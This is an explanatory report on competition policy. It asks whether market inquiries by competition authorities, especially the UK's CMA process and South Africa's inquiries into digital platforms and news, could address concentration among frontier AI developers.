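# Do competition market inquiries suit concentration among frontier AI developers?

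## What is a market inquiry, and why consider one for frontier AI?

A market inquiry is an examination of a whole market by a competition authority, the public body that enforces a country's rules on competition between businesses. The authority asks whether the market works well for the people and firms that buy in it. It does not accuse any company of breaking the law, and it may find nothing wrong. In the United Kingdom and some other countries, the authority can order changes to the market; elsewhere it can only publish findings and give advice. The competition authorities of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss key inputs into artificial intelligence (AI), according to the French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).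 A market inquiry is one tool these authorities could use to examine frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

The UK's inquiry into vets is a recent example of how the process works. In September 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, began reviewing veterinary care for household pets and asked the public and the profession for their views. When it closed the case in March 2026, the CMA reported that about 45,000 members of the public had replied, along with 11,000 people who work in the industry, a number equal to roughly a fifth of the country's vets and veterinary nurses.

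Large groups owned a tenth of the UK's vet practices in 2013, and six of them now own about 60%, according to the CMA's *Summary of final report* (2026). Average prices rose by 63% between 2016 and 2023, much faster than general inflation. For at least three of the groups, buying a practice raised its prices by 9% within four years, compared with its earlier trend. Some groups earned profits well above what the CMA would expect in a competitive market. Yet Martin Coleman, who chaired the inquiry, wrote that individual vets "work incredibly hard, act ethically and care about animal welfare", and the inquiry traced the main problem to a lack of clear information. Fewer than 40% of practices showed any prices on their websites.

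UK law calls such a finding an adverse effect on competition, which means that features of a market prevent, restrict or distort competition in it. The finding doesn't require any firm to be at fault, and it can lead to remedies, which are measures meant to correct the problem. For example, every vet practice, whether it belongs to a chain or to a single vet, will have to publish a price list, and none may charge more than £21 for a written prescription for a first medicine.

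### The ordinary branches of competition law and the gap between them

Most competition law starts with a firm suspected of breaking the rules or with a merger or acquisition. One branch bans agreements between rivals that restrict competition, such as a pact to fix prices or divide up customers. Another bans abuse of dominance, in which a firm with great market power uses it to exclude competitors or exploit customers. Merger control lets an authority examine a deal and block it if it would weaken competition. In Britain, the Competition Act 1998 contains the two bans and the Enterprise Act 2002 covers merger control. The European Union and the United States have counterparts to all three.

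An authority must suspect a breach before it can use either ban. In the UK, that suspicion usually comes from a complaint by a competitor or customer, or from a cartel member who confesses in the hope of lenient treatment, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Competition law investigations by UK authorities*. Merger control applies only to transactions, and often only to those above a certain size. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The EU normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, but Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, as Anda Bologa (2026) points out in *AI Antitrust*. Officials in Washington and Brussels are nonetheless asking questions about the purchase.

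A market can work badly even when no firms merge or break the law. For example, customers may be unable to compare offers, or the cost of entry may keep newcomers away. Ashurst notes in *The use of market studies and market investigations in UK competition law* that consumers may suffer significant harm even when firms act lawfully.

The gap is clearest in a market with only a few sellers, which may watch one another and keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit coordination. The ban on agreements covers it only where an authority can show an agreement or something close to one. In a market inquiry, the authority can investigate whether and why a coordinated outcome exists without establishing how the firms arrived at it, according to the CMA's (2026) guidance. The guidance also counts unintentional behaviour and failures to act as conduct, such as when a firm does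 not provide the information that rivals need to make their products work with its own.

The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026) describes market inquiries as forward-looking, meant to make a market work well in future rather than to decide who was at fault in the past. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes market studies, which lead to recommendations, from market investigations, in which the authority can also impose remedies. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has already published an advisory document on part of the AI industry. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) concerns competition among AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

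An inquiry has drawbacks for firms even when it finds no problem. The UK acknowledged in its contribution to the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025) that inquiries can create uncertainty, which discourages investment, and that answering requests for information burdens businesses. The CMA does not presume harm when it opens an inquiry, and the inquiry may end with no adverse finding. Its guidance gives the example of an inquiry into films on pay television, which ended that way in 2012.

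### The layers behind an AI product

A person who types a question into a chatbot sees only the last stage of a supply chain, which the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides into five layers. The first is the specialised chips that do the calculations. The second is the cloud companies that put those chips into data centres and rent out their computing power. The chips and data centres together are called compute. The third is data, meaning the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Developers use compute and data to train the fourth layer, foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that can write, reason or produce computer code. The fifth is applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which bring the models to users.

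Frontier AI developers work mainly in the model layer, though most also sell applications. The leading developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. The Associated Press reported in *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the guest list when G7 leaders discussed AI at Evian in June.

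Counting developers by value for money gives a larger group. The OECD plots the best performance available at each price and counts the companies whose models lie on that line. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and they include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. But a cheap model of moderate ability can lie on the line, so the count overstates how many companies compete to build the most capable models.

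### Foreclosure and contestability

Some companies work in several layers. Google sells cloud computing as well as models and applications, while a developer that owns no data centres has to rent them, perhaps from a rival. This creates a risk of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to something they need, such as chips, cloud capacity or customers. The CMA considers a rival foreclosed, even without going bankrupt, if it cannot enter or if a material disadvantage makes it compete less effectively.

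In remarks quoted by Bologa, Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gives the example of a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through lower prices or better access to compute. Each layer has its own version of the problem. The table draws on the OECD's list of risks.

| Layer | What makes entry hard | How a firm there could shut rivals out |
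|---|---|---|
| Chips | High fixed costs, long development times, software that ties customers to one maker | Preferential supply to the largest buyers or to its own business |
| Cloud | Heavy capital spending, customers who find switching costly | Better prices for its own AI products, bundles with other services |
| Data | Advantages for services that already have many users | Exclusive deals for high-quality data |
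| Models | The cost of training, and learning that builds up with experience | Selective access to its most capable models |
| Applications | Users who stay where other users are | Default settings, exclusive distribution, bundles with existing products |

Links between layers can save costs and produce services that work well together. The CMA treats them as a threat only where the firm has significant market power in at least one of the linked markets. If the firm lacks that power, a rival can buy what it needs from another supplier.

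Contestability is how easily a rival can enter a market and displace its leaders, whatever the leaders' current market shares. The OECD regards it as the critical issue for AI. It estimates that models stay among the best value for their price for only a few months, which suggests strong competition. But it expects threats to contestability to grow, because a few companies control key inputs and early leaders may benefit from each additional user.

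The CMA's guidance warns that past entry does not prove that entry was easy or that it will happen again, since the next entrant may face different conditions. This matters for frontier AI because costs are rising fast. Reiko Aoki's *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026) proposes that authorities track several indicators together, including entry, innovation, customer switching and access to strategic inputs, and change the weight of each as the technology develops. Maximilian Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) argues that the structure of the market is not yet settled. Its four scenarios depend on how much capital a developer will need and whether models become interchangeable. In one, many companies catch up with the leaders and models resemble generic medicines. In another, each generation costs more than the last and only the largest technology companies can keep going.

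### Concentration and harm

A market is concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. Concentration can harm customers, which under UK law means higher prices, lower quality, less choice or less innovation, but a concentrated market may still serve them well. The vets case shows why an authority has to check for harm. Five of the six large groups grew mainly by buying practices. The sixth, Pets at Home, grew by opening new ones, and its customers were about as satisfied with the cost as those of independent vets (the difference was not statistically significant).

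AI markets can be concentrated even while prices fall. A handful of companies supply most of the world's AI chips and cloud computing, yet the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That fall does not settle whether competition is working well, partly because AI agents use far more computation per task, so they can cost more to run even as the unit price drops. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey argue that market power in AI would both raise the price of AI and lower the wages of the workers it displaces.

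Even market shares are hard to measure. Stefan Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines turnover, volume of use, downloads and web traffic, and finds that comparable data for the whole market are difficult to obtain. For example, a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines adds nothing to the developer's turnover. Thomas argues that where shares are unreliable, the usual steps of defining a market, calculating shares and judging market power merge into one analysis of how competition works. An inquiry may suit this analysis because the CMA already treats concentration as one indicator among several and does not have to define the market precisely.

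### Structural and behavioural remedies

A structural remedy changes who owns what. In 2009, for example, the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main airports in the Scottish lowlands. A behavioural remedy, such as the price lists and fee caps for vets, changes how firms must act without changing ownership.

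Behavioural remedies keep investments and efficient combinations intact, but someone has to write, monitor and enforce them. According to the CMA's guidance, a duty to give access on "fair and reasonable" terms may be too vague to enforce, a firm under a price cap may cut quality instead, and a ban on long contracts can remove the incentive to compete for new business. Enforcement may also be too slow for a fast-moving market, and vague rules do the most damage where products change often, so both weaknesses bear directly on AI.

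### Three tests for an inquiry into frontier AI

A market inquiry suits frontier AI if it can diagnose the problem, fix it through remedies, and do both without weakening the developers' cooperation on safety.

Diagnosis means finding which layer, if any, holds the bottleneck and showing that it harms customers. In the UK the standard is the balance of probabilities, so the authority must conclude that an adverse effect is more likely than not. It would have to do so for a market whose leaders change within months. People disagree about whether this rapid change is a reason to wait. Supporters of intervention believe a hands-off approach to the early internet let monopolies form, while opponents fear that scrutiny would slow innovation. The OECD warns that early action may hamper innovation and that late action may come after the leaders have entrenched themselves.

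To pass the test on remedies, an inquiry must produce measures that work on the layer where the problem lies and impose a burden proportionate to the harm. Companies in the United States and China develop the overwhelming majority of leading models, so an authority elsewhere might find a problem that it has little power to fix at its source.

Safety cooperation is joint work by competing developers to reduce risks, such as sharing incident reports or agreeing on common tests. Some proposals go as far as pacing agreements, under which developers would slow the training or release of more capable models, and these caused a dispute in 2026. An inquiry could either support or restrict safety cooperation. The CMA accepts that cooperation between rivals can benefit customers, and in an earlier inquiry into doorstep lending its predecessor required the largest lenders to share borrowers' repayment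 records. But if the CMA finds that shared information helps firms to coordinate, it is more likely to consider stopping the exchange.

The same difficulty affects staged release, in which a developer gives a new model first to selected users for safety reasons. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models as a possible form of foreclosure, and staged release and foreclosure can look alike from outside. UK law's list of harms to customers does not include dangers to people who never buy the product, although the CMA recognises that safety rules can justify a barrier to entry. Enforcers have not settled their view. In September 2026 the EU's top antitrust official raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, while a senior American official said enforcers must hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they pose a problem, according to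 Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

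## What powers does a market inquiry have, and how does it run?

An authority's powers to gather information and order changes through a market inquiry vary by country. The UK has long experience of binding inquiries, and the CMA can examine a market through a market review, a market study or a market investigation. The law requires more evidence and consultation when the possible consequences are greater, and only a market investigation lets the CMA order changes. The CMA doesn't have to use these tools in sequence. For example, it opened its investigation of mobile radio networks without doing a study first.

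### The UK process, stage by stage

A market review is a quick check for possible problems. No statute sets its procedure or length, and firms supply evidence voluntarily. The CMA can end a review by giving advice, accepting binding promises from firms (called undertakings), or starting a market investigation. Its review of road fuel in 2022 took one month and led to a market study.

The CMA's Board decides whether to launch a market study, which can last up to 12 months. The CMA can then legally require firms to hand over information as it assesses whether the market adversely affects consumers. In March 2026, it opened a study of private dentistry. CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell (2026) reported in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* that patients cannot make well-informed choices and that some regions lack staff. She also found that government decisions about the National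 Health Service affect how private dentists behave, so ministers may need to provide part of any solution.

A study's recommendations take effect only if someone else acts on them. The CMA recommended a scheme to help drivers find the cheapest petrol when it finished its road fuel study in July 2023. The government made the regulations for the scheme in December 2025, 29 months later.

The CMA can open a market investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an adverse effect on competition in the UK. Even then, it can decline. The UK told the OECD that, before opening one, the CMA should have a clear idea of the problem and expect to need its power to make orders. If a market study leads the CMA to propose an investigation, it must consult on the proposal.

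The investigation can last 18 months, with an extension of up to six. The CMA can again compel firms to provide information, and it must consult on its findings and proposed remedies. It now has to decide whether there is an adverse effect on competition, and reasonable suspicion is no longer enough. If it finds one, it can order firms to change how they behave, for example by publishing information or keeping prices under a cap, or to sell part of their business. It can also accept undertakings or make recommendations. A 2024 law allows it to test some remedies before making them final.

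The CMA then has up to six months to put the remedies into effect. It can extend this by four months, and a trial of the remedies may change the timetable. The longest route takes 46 months, with 12 for the study, 24 for the investigation and ten for implementation. An inquiry that began in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, could still have been finishing its orders in December 2026.

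The UK told the OECD that very few markets need, or could justify, a process of about three years. The CMA planned to finish a recent study of civil engineering in ten months. Under its guidance, the CMA may also focus on a few issues when it needs a quick result, such as when it wants to shape a market that is still forming. That option could suit AI, but the guidance also links using remedy powers in complex cases to a more rigorous assessment. A quick inquiry is therefore more likely to end in advice than in an order to sell a data centre.

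### Who decides, and who else can step in

The Board launches studies and investigations, but a separate inquiry group runs each investigation. Its members come from a panel of about 30 outsiders whom the business secretary appoints, according to the UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation paper on reform. The Board may advise the group on what to examine but has no part in the group's statutory decisions. At least two-thirds of the group must agree before it can find an adverse effect on competition.

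A firm can challenge a decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether the decision was lawful, rational and fair, and does not decide the case afresh.

The CMA does not fully control which markets it investigates. Eight sector regulators can study markets in their own fields and then oblige the CMA to investigate them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, started the cloud computing investigation this way. Ministers can also require an investigation if the CMA refuses or delays.

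The business secretary can also intervene when an inquiry raises a defined public interest issue. The secretary may ask the CMA to examine that issue alongside competition, or may keep it and leave only competition to the CMA. National security is currently the only such issue, but the secretary can add others by order. A government could therefore make AI safety a formal consideration in an inquiry without passing a new Act, even though the ordinary test covers only harm to competition.

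### Binding inquiries in other countries

South Africa's system is the closest to the UK's. Its Competition Commission could only make recommendations until amendments to the Competition Act took effect in 2019. When it finds an adverse effect on competition, it can now impose most remedies itself, but it must ask the Competition Tribunal to order the sale of a business. It has 18 months to complete an inquiry, and this period can be extended. The Act also requires it to consider small businesses and firms owned by historically disadvantaged people.

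Germany added section 32f to its competition act in November 2023. It lets the national authority, the Bundeskartellamt, issue orders after completing a sector inquiry. The target is 18 months for the inquiry and another 18 months for the orders. To issue them, the authority must find a significant and continuing malfunction of competition and conclude that its ordinary powers are unlikely to cure it. "Continuing" means that the problem has lasted for three years and shows no sign of ending within the next two.

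The Bundeskartellamt can then order firms to give rivals access to data or technical interfaces, or to separate parts of their business internally. It can force a sale only as a last resort, and only by the most powerful firms. If the sale price is below the assessed value, the state must pay the firm half the difference. The three-year rule makes section 32f awkward to apply to frontier AI, where a harmful bottleneck could form and cause damage in much less time.

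Italy's government introduced its tool in an August 2023 decree, in an article on air fares. But the Council of State, which advises the government on legal matters, confirmed in 2024 that the power covers every sector. If a sector inquiry finds competition problems that harm consumers, the Italian authority can impose any necessary and proportionate remedy, including structural ones. Denmark followed in July 2024 with a tool that can only require changes in conduct, while Norway's, in force since July 2025, also allows structural remedies.

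### Inquiries that end in a report

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can open a sector inquiry when rigid prices or other signs suggest that something is restricting competition. It can demand information and inspect companies' premises, but it cannot order remedies through the inquiry. If the evidence points to a breach of the law, it must open a separate case against a particular firm. After the Commission's inquiry into energy in the 2000s, for example, the German company E.ON agreed to sell its electricity transmission network to settle a separate abuse of dominance case.

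The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can order companies to file reports on their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing, and then publish what it learns. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. The FTC would have had to bring a case or write a rule to change anything in the market.

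| Tool | Since | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation | 2003 | Changes in conduct, or the sale of a business |
| South African market inquiry | 2019 (binding form) | Changes in conduct; a sale only through the Tribunal |
| Italian sector inquiry with remedies | 2023 | Changes in conduct or structure |
| German section 32f | 2023 | Changes in conduct; a sale as a last resort |
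| Danish market investigation | 2024 | Changes in conduct |
| Norwegian market investigation | 2025 | Changes in conduct or structure |
| EU sector inquiry | 2004 (present rules) | Nothing |
| US section 6(b) study | 1914 | Nothing beyond the filing of reports |

The United States, home to the leading frontier developers, can collect the information but cannot impose a remedy on the strength of a study.

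### Why the EU chose the Digital Markets Act instead

The EU came close to adopting a tool like the UK's. In June 2020 the Commission consulted on four versions of a New Competition Tool. They differed in whether the tool would apply only to dominant firms or to any market with a structural problem, and in whether it would cover the whole economy or only some sectors, such as digital markets. The Commission was particularly concerned about markets that "tip", where one company pulls so far ahead that rivals cannot recover.

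The Commission was also preparing fixed rules for large online platforms, and in December 2020 it proposed only those rules, as the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes a list of duties on large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission argued that problems were most evident in a small set of digital services. It had already dealt with many of the same practices in individual cases, so it could write rules against them without investigating each market again. A tool covering the whole economy also faced more opposition. Business associations objected that it would give the Commission wide discretion over companies that had obeyed the law.

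The DMA includes part of the 2020 plan as a narrower procedure, which it calls a "market investigation". The Commission can use it to designate a gatekeeper, to deal with one that repeatedly breaks the rules, or to consider whether the list of services and duties needs updating. Only a gatekeeper that repeatedly breaks the rules can face structural remedies.

Each approach has a drawback for AI. A list of duties works quickly once it applies, but legislators must know in advance which services and practices to include. The DMA covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no category for foundation models, because the EU agreed the text before ChatGPT appeared. With a general tool, the Commission could have examined models without new legislation, but it would have had to build its case from the beginning.

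### The case for and against binding inquiries

Supporters value market inquiries because they can address problems that no single company caused. An order can bind every firm in a market at once, so the first to change does not lose business to those that wait. The UK government credits a CMA order on retail banking with enabling open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies. It also cites a CMA estimate that the regulator's work on markets brought consumers more than £5 billion in direct benefits over three years. However, the CMA was assessing its own work, and the figure excludes what firms spent on complying and any investment they decided against.

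Critics object that the tool makes the law hard to predict. A company may follow every rule and still have to sell part of its business, and the appeal tribunal will not reconsider the merits. *Compete Overhaul*, an article on the UK reforms by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, makes a similar argument about start-ups. A founder with a new kind of AI service has few precedents to consult, and investors may hold back if they cannot foresee how the CMA will act. The think tank also wants appeals on the merits, but for merger cases.

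The paper does not estimate how much investment this uncertainty has deterred. Companies have some protection, since the CMA does not fine them for past conduct in a market investigation and must show that its remedies are proportionate. Predictability is still a serious concern for AI developers, who commit billions of dollars to data centres years before they earn anything from them. An inquiry that left the ownership of those data centres in doubt for 46 months could deter the new entrants it was meant to help.

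### Strategic market status

The UK now has a separate system for the largest digital companies, and UK market inquiries have begun to pass problems to it. Since 1 January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on it. It must also have an annual turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

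The CMA has nine months to investigate whether to designate a firm, with a possible extension, and a designation lasts five years. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, rules written for that firm, such as a duty to treat users fairly or to make its products work with rivals' products. For a deeper problem, it can investigate further and make a pro-competition intervention, which can go as far as separating businesses. It can fine a firm that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

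The Board itself must decide whether to open a designation investigation. It normally leaves the designation and the rules that follow to a committee in which at least half the members are not CMA staff. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates finance, can recommend that the CMA use these powers, and the CMA must reply publicly within 90 days.

In 2025 the CMA finished market investigations into cloud services and into mobile browsers and cloud gaming. In both, it recommended using the SMS regime instead of making its own orders. Under that regime, the CMA can revise conduct requirements as a company's behaviour changes, which suits fast-moving markets better than a single set of orders. But this route takes longer, because designation requires a new investigation with its own test and consultation. In its *Proposed decision* (October 2026), the CMA proposed designating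 Microsoft for its business software. It must make a final decision by 13 February 2027.

Frontier developers may not fit the regime easily. A firm's power must be "entrenched", meaning likely to last, and the CMA has to look at least five years ahead. If the lead among developers changes hands every few months, the CMA would find it hard to designate any one of them, however large its revenue. When the CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries that appear with search results but left out the Gemini assistant. A market inquiry has no such threshold, and it could cover small developers and chip suppliers as well as the largest firms.

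### The reform under way

In January 2026 the UK government proposed replacing market studies and market investigations with a single procedure. It argued that the CMA has to choose between the two before it can compel firms to give evidence, and so may pick the wrong one. A case that moves from a study to an investigation also gets new decision-makers partway through, and the combined process often takes more than 30 months.

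Under the proposal, the CMA would publish either a final report or a provisional finding of harm within six to 12 months. For light remedies, such as making firms publish information, it would finish within another six months. For price controls and other intrusive measures, it would consult a second time and take about another 12 months. Most cases would end within 18 to 24 months. The legal limit would be 24 months, with a possible six-month extension, so an AI inquiry that led to major remedies could use all of that time.

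The government also suggested a single legal test, an adverse effect on consumers. The CMA supported the change in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, arguing that a market can serve consumers badly even when competition is effective, for example when loyal customers pay more than new ones. The Entrepreneurs Network objected that the new procedure would combine the lower threshold of a market study with the powers of an investigation.

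The new test could make it easier for the CMA to act on harm to users of frontier AI, because it would not have to prove that weak competition caused the harm. But acting on a few companies' control of the chip supply could become harder, because the CMA would have to link that concentration to consumer harm, and the price of using a model of a given quality has so far been falling.

Committees of the Board would replace the panel, and at least half their members would be non-executive directors and outside experts. Supporters expect more consistent decisions and clearer accountability to Parliament. The consumer group Which? called the reasoning for abolishing the panel flawed, though it saw clearer benefits in the proposals on markets. The CMA welcomed most of the package but worried that giving ministers a bigger role in approving its guidance might conflict with its independence.

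The government also wants the CMA to review every remedy at least once every ten years and to consider an expiry date for each. Sector regulators would lose the power to force an investigation, which Ofcom used for cloud computing, but the CMA would have to consider their requests and reply within a set time.

Ministers announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws, on 13 May 2026. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright understood the official summary to mean that a new model of decision-making would replace the panel. The Entrepreneurs Network was more cautious, noting that ministers had promised to complete most reviews within 18 to 24 months but had not confirmed the single procedure, the consumer test or the end of the panel.

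The bill then lost momentum when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister and Andy Burnham replaced him in July. The Entrepreneurs Network reported that the change had put the legislative programme on hold. By September, however, Menon (2026), in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, saw signs of continuity because the new business secretary had kept the instruction that the CMA should support economic growth. A separate consultation, which closed on 25 September, would not change market inquiries. It covered enforcement, regulatory appeals and collective lawsuits, according to Wiggin's *Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime*.

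At the end of October the UK government was still analysing responses to the January proposals, according to its *Refining our competition regime* web page. Until Parliament passes a new law, the CMA would have to run any inquiry into frontier AI under the existing rules. The panel would lead the investigation, and the whole process could take 46 months.

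## What have market inquiries found and ordered in digital markets?

The nearest precedents for an inquiry into frontier AI are inquiries into online platforms, such as search engines, app stores, marketplaces and social networks. Authorities in South Africa, the UK and Australia published several between 2019 and 2025. The authorities described similar problems, but only South Africa's inquiries ended in binding terms for the companies.

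### South Africa's inquiry into online platforms

South Africa's Competition Commission opened its inquiry into online intermediation platforms in May 2021. These platforms connect businesses with consumers and usually charge the businesses. The inquiry covered online shops, travel agencies, food delivery, app stores, property and car listings, and general search. It was the country's first inquiry with binding powers, according to the law firm ENS's *Competition Commission Releases Long-awaited Final Report On Online Intermediation Platforms Market Inquiry* (2023).

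The authority sent out two rounds of information requests, surveyed businesses that use the platforms, and held six weeks of hearings, some of them in private. In the presentation *Competition Law and Policy Approaches Towards Digital Platforms and Ecosystems*, Govinda (2024), one of the authority's economists, counted about 1,200 exchanges with interested parties. The authority published provisional findings in July 2022, spent months negotiating remedies with the companies, partly to limit appeals, and published its final report on 31 July 2023.

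### The Takealot order

Takealot, the country's leading online retailer, sells its own stock and runs a marketplace on the same website, where independent businesses list their products. It stores and delivers their goods for a fee. The authority found that Takealot had a dominant share of all online sales, even counting sales on other retailers' and manufacturers' websites. Its position was even stronger in services to marketplace sellers.

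Takealot had a conflict of interest because it set the rules of a marketplace in which it also competed. The table is based on BusinessTech's *Takealot ordered to make massive changes to ease competition* (2023), which describes the final report.

| What the authority found | How it hurt independent sellers | What it ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Takealot barred sellers from charging less on their own websites | Sellers could not draw customers away from Takealot with lower prices | Drop the rule and tell every seller |
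| It stopped sellers from offering certain brands | Its own retail division faced less competition on those products | End such bans unless the supplier asks for them |
| Its retail staff used sellers' data | Takealot could copy products that sellers had tested at their own risk | Separate retail from the marketplace and cut off retail's access to the data |
| Its buyers put pressure on suppliers | Suppliers charged sellers more or threatened to stop supplying them | Extend the staff code of conduct and the independent complaints channel to cover this |
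| The "Buy Box", the offer most shoppers choose, showed the cheapest item already in the warehouse | Takealot's own goods were usually in the warehouse | Show the cheapest offer regardless of delivery time, and the fastest |
| Disputes over returns and lost stock dragged on | Sellers bore the cost in the meantime | Settle within 60 days, or the seller wins |

The order did not require the company to sell any of its businesses, although news reports described it as a split. TechCentral explained that the two operations would have to deal with each other at arm's length. This is a behavioural remedy, so it works only if someone can check that retail staff no longer see the sellers' data.

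The authority also required Takealot to charge businesses owned by historically disadvantaged people no subscription fee for three months and to give them at least R2,000 (about $110) in advertising credit. It expected any other large online retailer to follow similar rules, including Amazon, which had not yet entered the market.

Takealot said the findings wrongly treated it and its food delivery service, Mr D, as "leading platforms" when they competed in "dynamic markets", according to Daily Investor's *Takealot fires back*. The company also complained that the authority had ignored larger physical retailers and foreign sites such as Shein and AliExpress (Crouth, 2023, *Competition Commission missed the point; there are much larger competitors, says Takealot*).

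The authority based its reasoning partly on how much sellers depend on Takealot. A shopper can buy a kettle in a supermarket or from Shein, but a small firm that wants to sell through a South African online marketplace has few alternatives, so Takealot's objection is stronger for shoppers than for sellers. The same distinction matters in AI, where a person can switch chatbots in minutes but a developer may struggle to find another supplier with enough chips.

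The authority later made this approach more general in non-binding guidance of February 2026. It said it would look beyond market definition and market shares when judging a platform's power, and consider how far businesses depend on the platform, according to Werksmans' *South Africa’s Digital Markets Regime Has Arrived* (2026).

A commentator in Daily Maverick (2023) objected to the separation itself, arguing that every supermarket sells its own brands beside those of its suppliers, and that this competition stops suppliers from overcharging. The order still allows Takealot to sell its own products. But supermarkets also see how well their suppliers' goods sell, so the comparison has some force against the ban on using sellers' data. Takealot initially resisted, but by June 2024 it had accepted the findings and was carrying out the order, according to Govinda.

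### Search, app stores, travel and food delivery

The rest of the inquiry covered companies with much larger businesses abroad. Google handled more than 90% of South African searches, so smaller platforms relied on it to reach customers. The authority found that these platforms struggled to be seen because large rivals could outbid them for advertisements and then appear again in the unpaid results. Google also gave its own travel and shopping services better positions on the page.

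The authority required Google to display smaller South African platforms for free in a special panel, and to add a national flag and a search filter that help users find them. Google also had to provide R180 million in advertising credits and R150 million in training and other support, together worth about $18 million at the time. To stop Google from favouring its own services, the authority told it to make the same changes in South Africa that the DMA required in Europe.

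Apple and Google charged a commission on in-app payments and did not let developers tell users they could pay elsewhere. The authority found that this left the two companies free to set high commissions. It ordered them to promote South African apps in their stores and to let apps direct customers to the developer's own website.

Booking.com barred hotels from offering lower prices on competing travel sites, a rule known as wide price parity. The rule protected its commission, since a rival that charged hotels less could not win customers with cheaper rooms. A narrower rule kept hotels from undercutting Booking.com on their own websites. The authority ordered the company to remove both rules.

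In food delivery, Uber Eats and Mr D charged independent restaurants much higher commissions than chains. The companies' financial reports showed that costs did not explain the difference. Uber Eats had to offer restaurants a choice of commission levels, while Mr D had to give independents rebates and advertising credits. Both had to remind customers from time to time that menu prices in the app may be higher than in the restaurant. The authority also stopped national chains from choosing a delivery app for their franchisees. It found that the platforms had sometimes sold below cost and driven out local services, but it only issued a warning.

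The only structural measure concerned property listings. Large estate agencies owned shares in the website Private Property, which had offered them the shares to secure their listings. The authority asked the Competition Tribunal to order the agencies to sell their shares.

Companies helped to shape the legally binding remedies that the Competition Commission of South Africa set for leading digital platforms. Five of the twelve platforms accepted their remedies and five appealed, according to the Commission's *Enforcing competition law in digital markets and ecosystems* (2024), a paper for a United Nations meeting. A company that appeals has to prove that the decision harms it. The Commission opened settlement talks to avoid long litigation, and most of the companies that had appealed then agreed to terms. BusinessLIVE's *New rules rattle online retailers as watchdog acts for small business*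 (2023) reported that the Commission had dropped many of its early proposals for Apple, Google and Booking.com.

### South Africa's inquiry into news and AI

In October 2023 the authority opened an inquiry into digital platforms and the news media that also covered AI chatbots. It gathered evidence through five rounds of information requests, public and private hearings, a consumer survey and a focus group.

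The provisional report, published in February 2025, estimated that Google gained about R800 million from South African news in 2023 and sent news websites visitors worth about R200 million in return. The authority put the yearly imbalance at R300 million to R400 million, less than the difference between those two estimates, according to the Press Council's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025). The authority also found that Google's ranking favoured foreign outlets.

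AI made the problem worse because people read AI-generated summaries instead of visiting the news sites, and AI companies collected articles for training without paying. The authority noted that news makes up only a small part of training data. Individual South African publishers were too small to attract licensing deals, though together they might have something valuable to sell, according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*.

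In its provisional report, the authority proposed that Google pay up to R500 million a year for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *South Africa Penalizes Google, Meta for Antitrust Moves* (2025). The final report of November 2025 contained a negotiated package worth R688 million (about $40 million) over five years, little more than a quarter of the original maximum of R2.5 billion. Google had already promised R114 million of that package the year before, according to the breakdown in Markovitz's *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report* (2025).

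Microsoft agreed to license news from five more national publishers for its MSN service. Meta agreed to open a media liaison office and make it easier for publishers to earn money on its platforms, and TikTok agreed to introduce its publisher tools. X did not take part in the negotiations, so the authority imposed remedies on it and gave it 20 days to appeal.

AI companies, including OpenAI, must give South African publishers the same controls over their content that they offer in the EU. Publishers can keep their articles out of model training and AI-generated summaries, and the companies must run training sessions twice a year. South Africa's competition authority did not require the companies to pay for material they had already used or create a licensing scheme itself. Instead, it recommended that the government exempt news publishers from part of competition law so that they could bargain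 together, including over AI licences, because each was too weak to negotiate alone.

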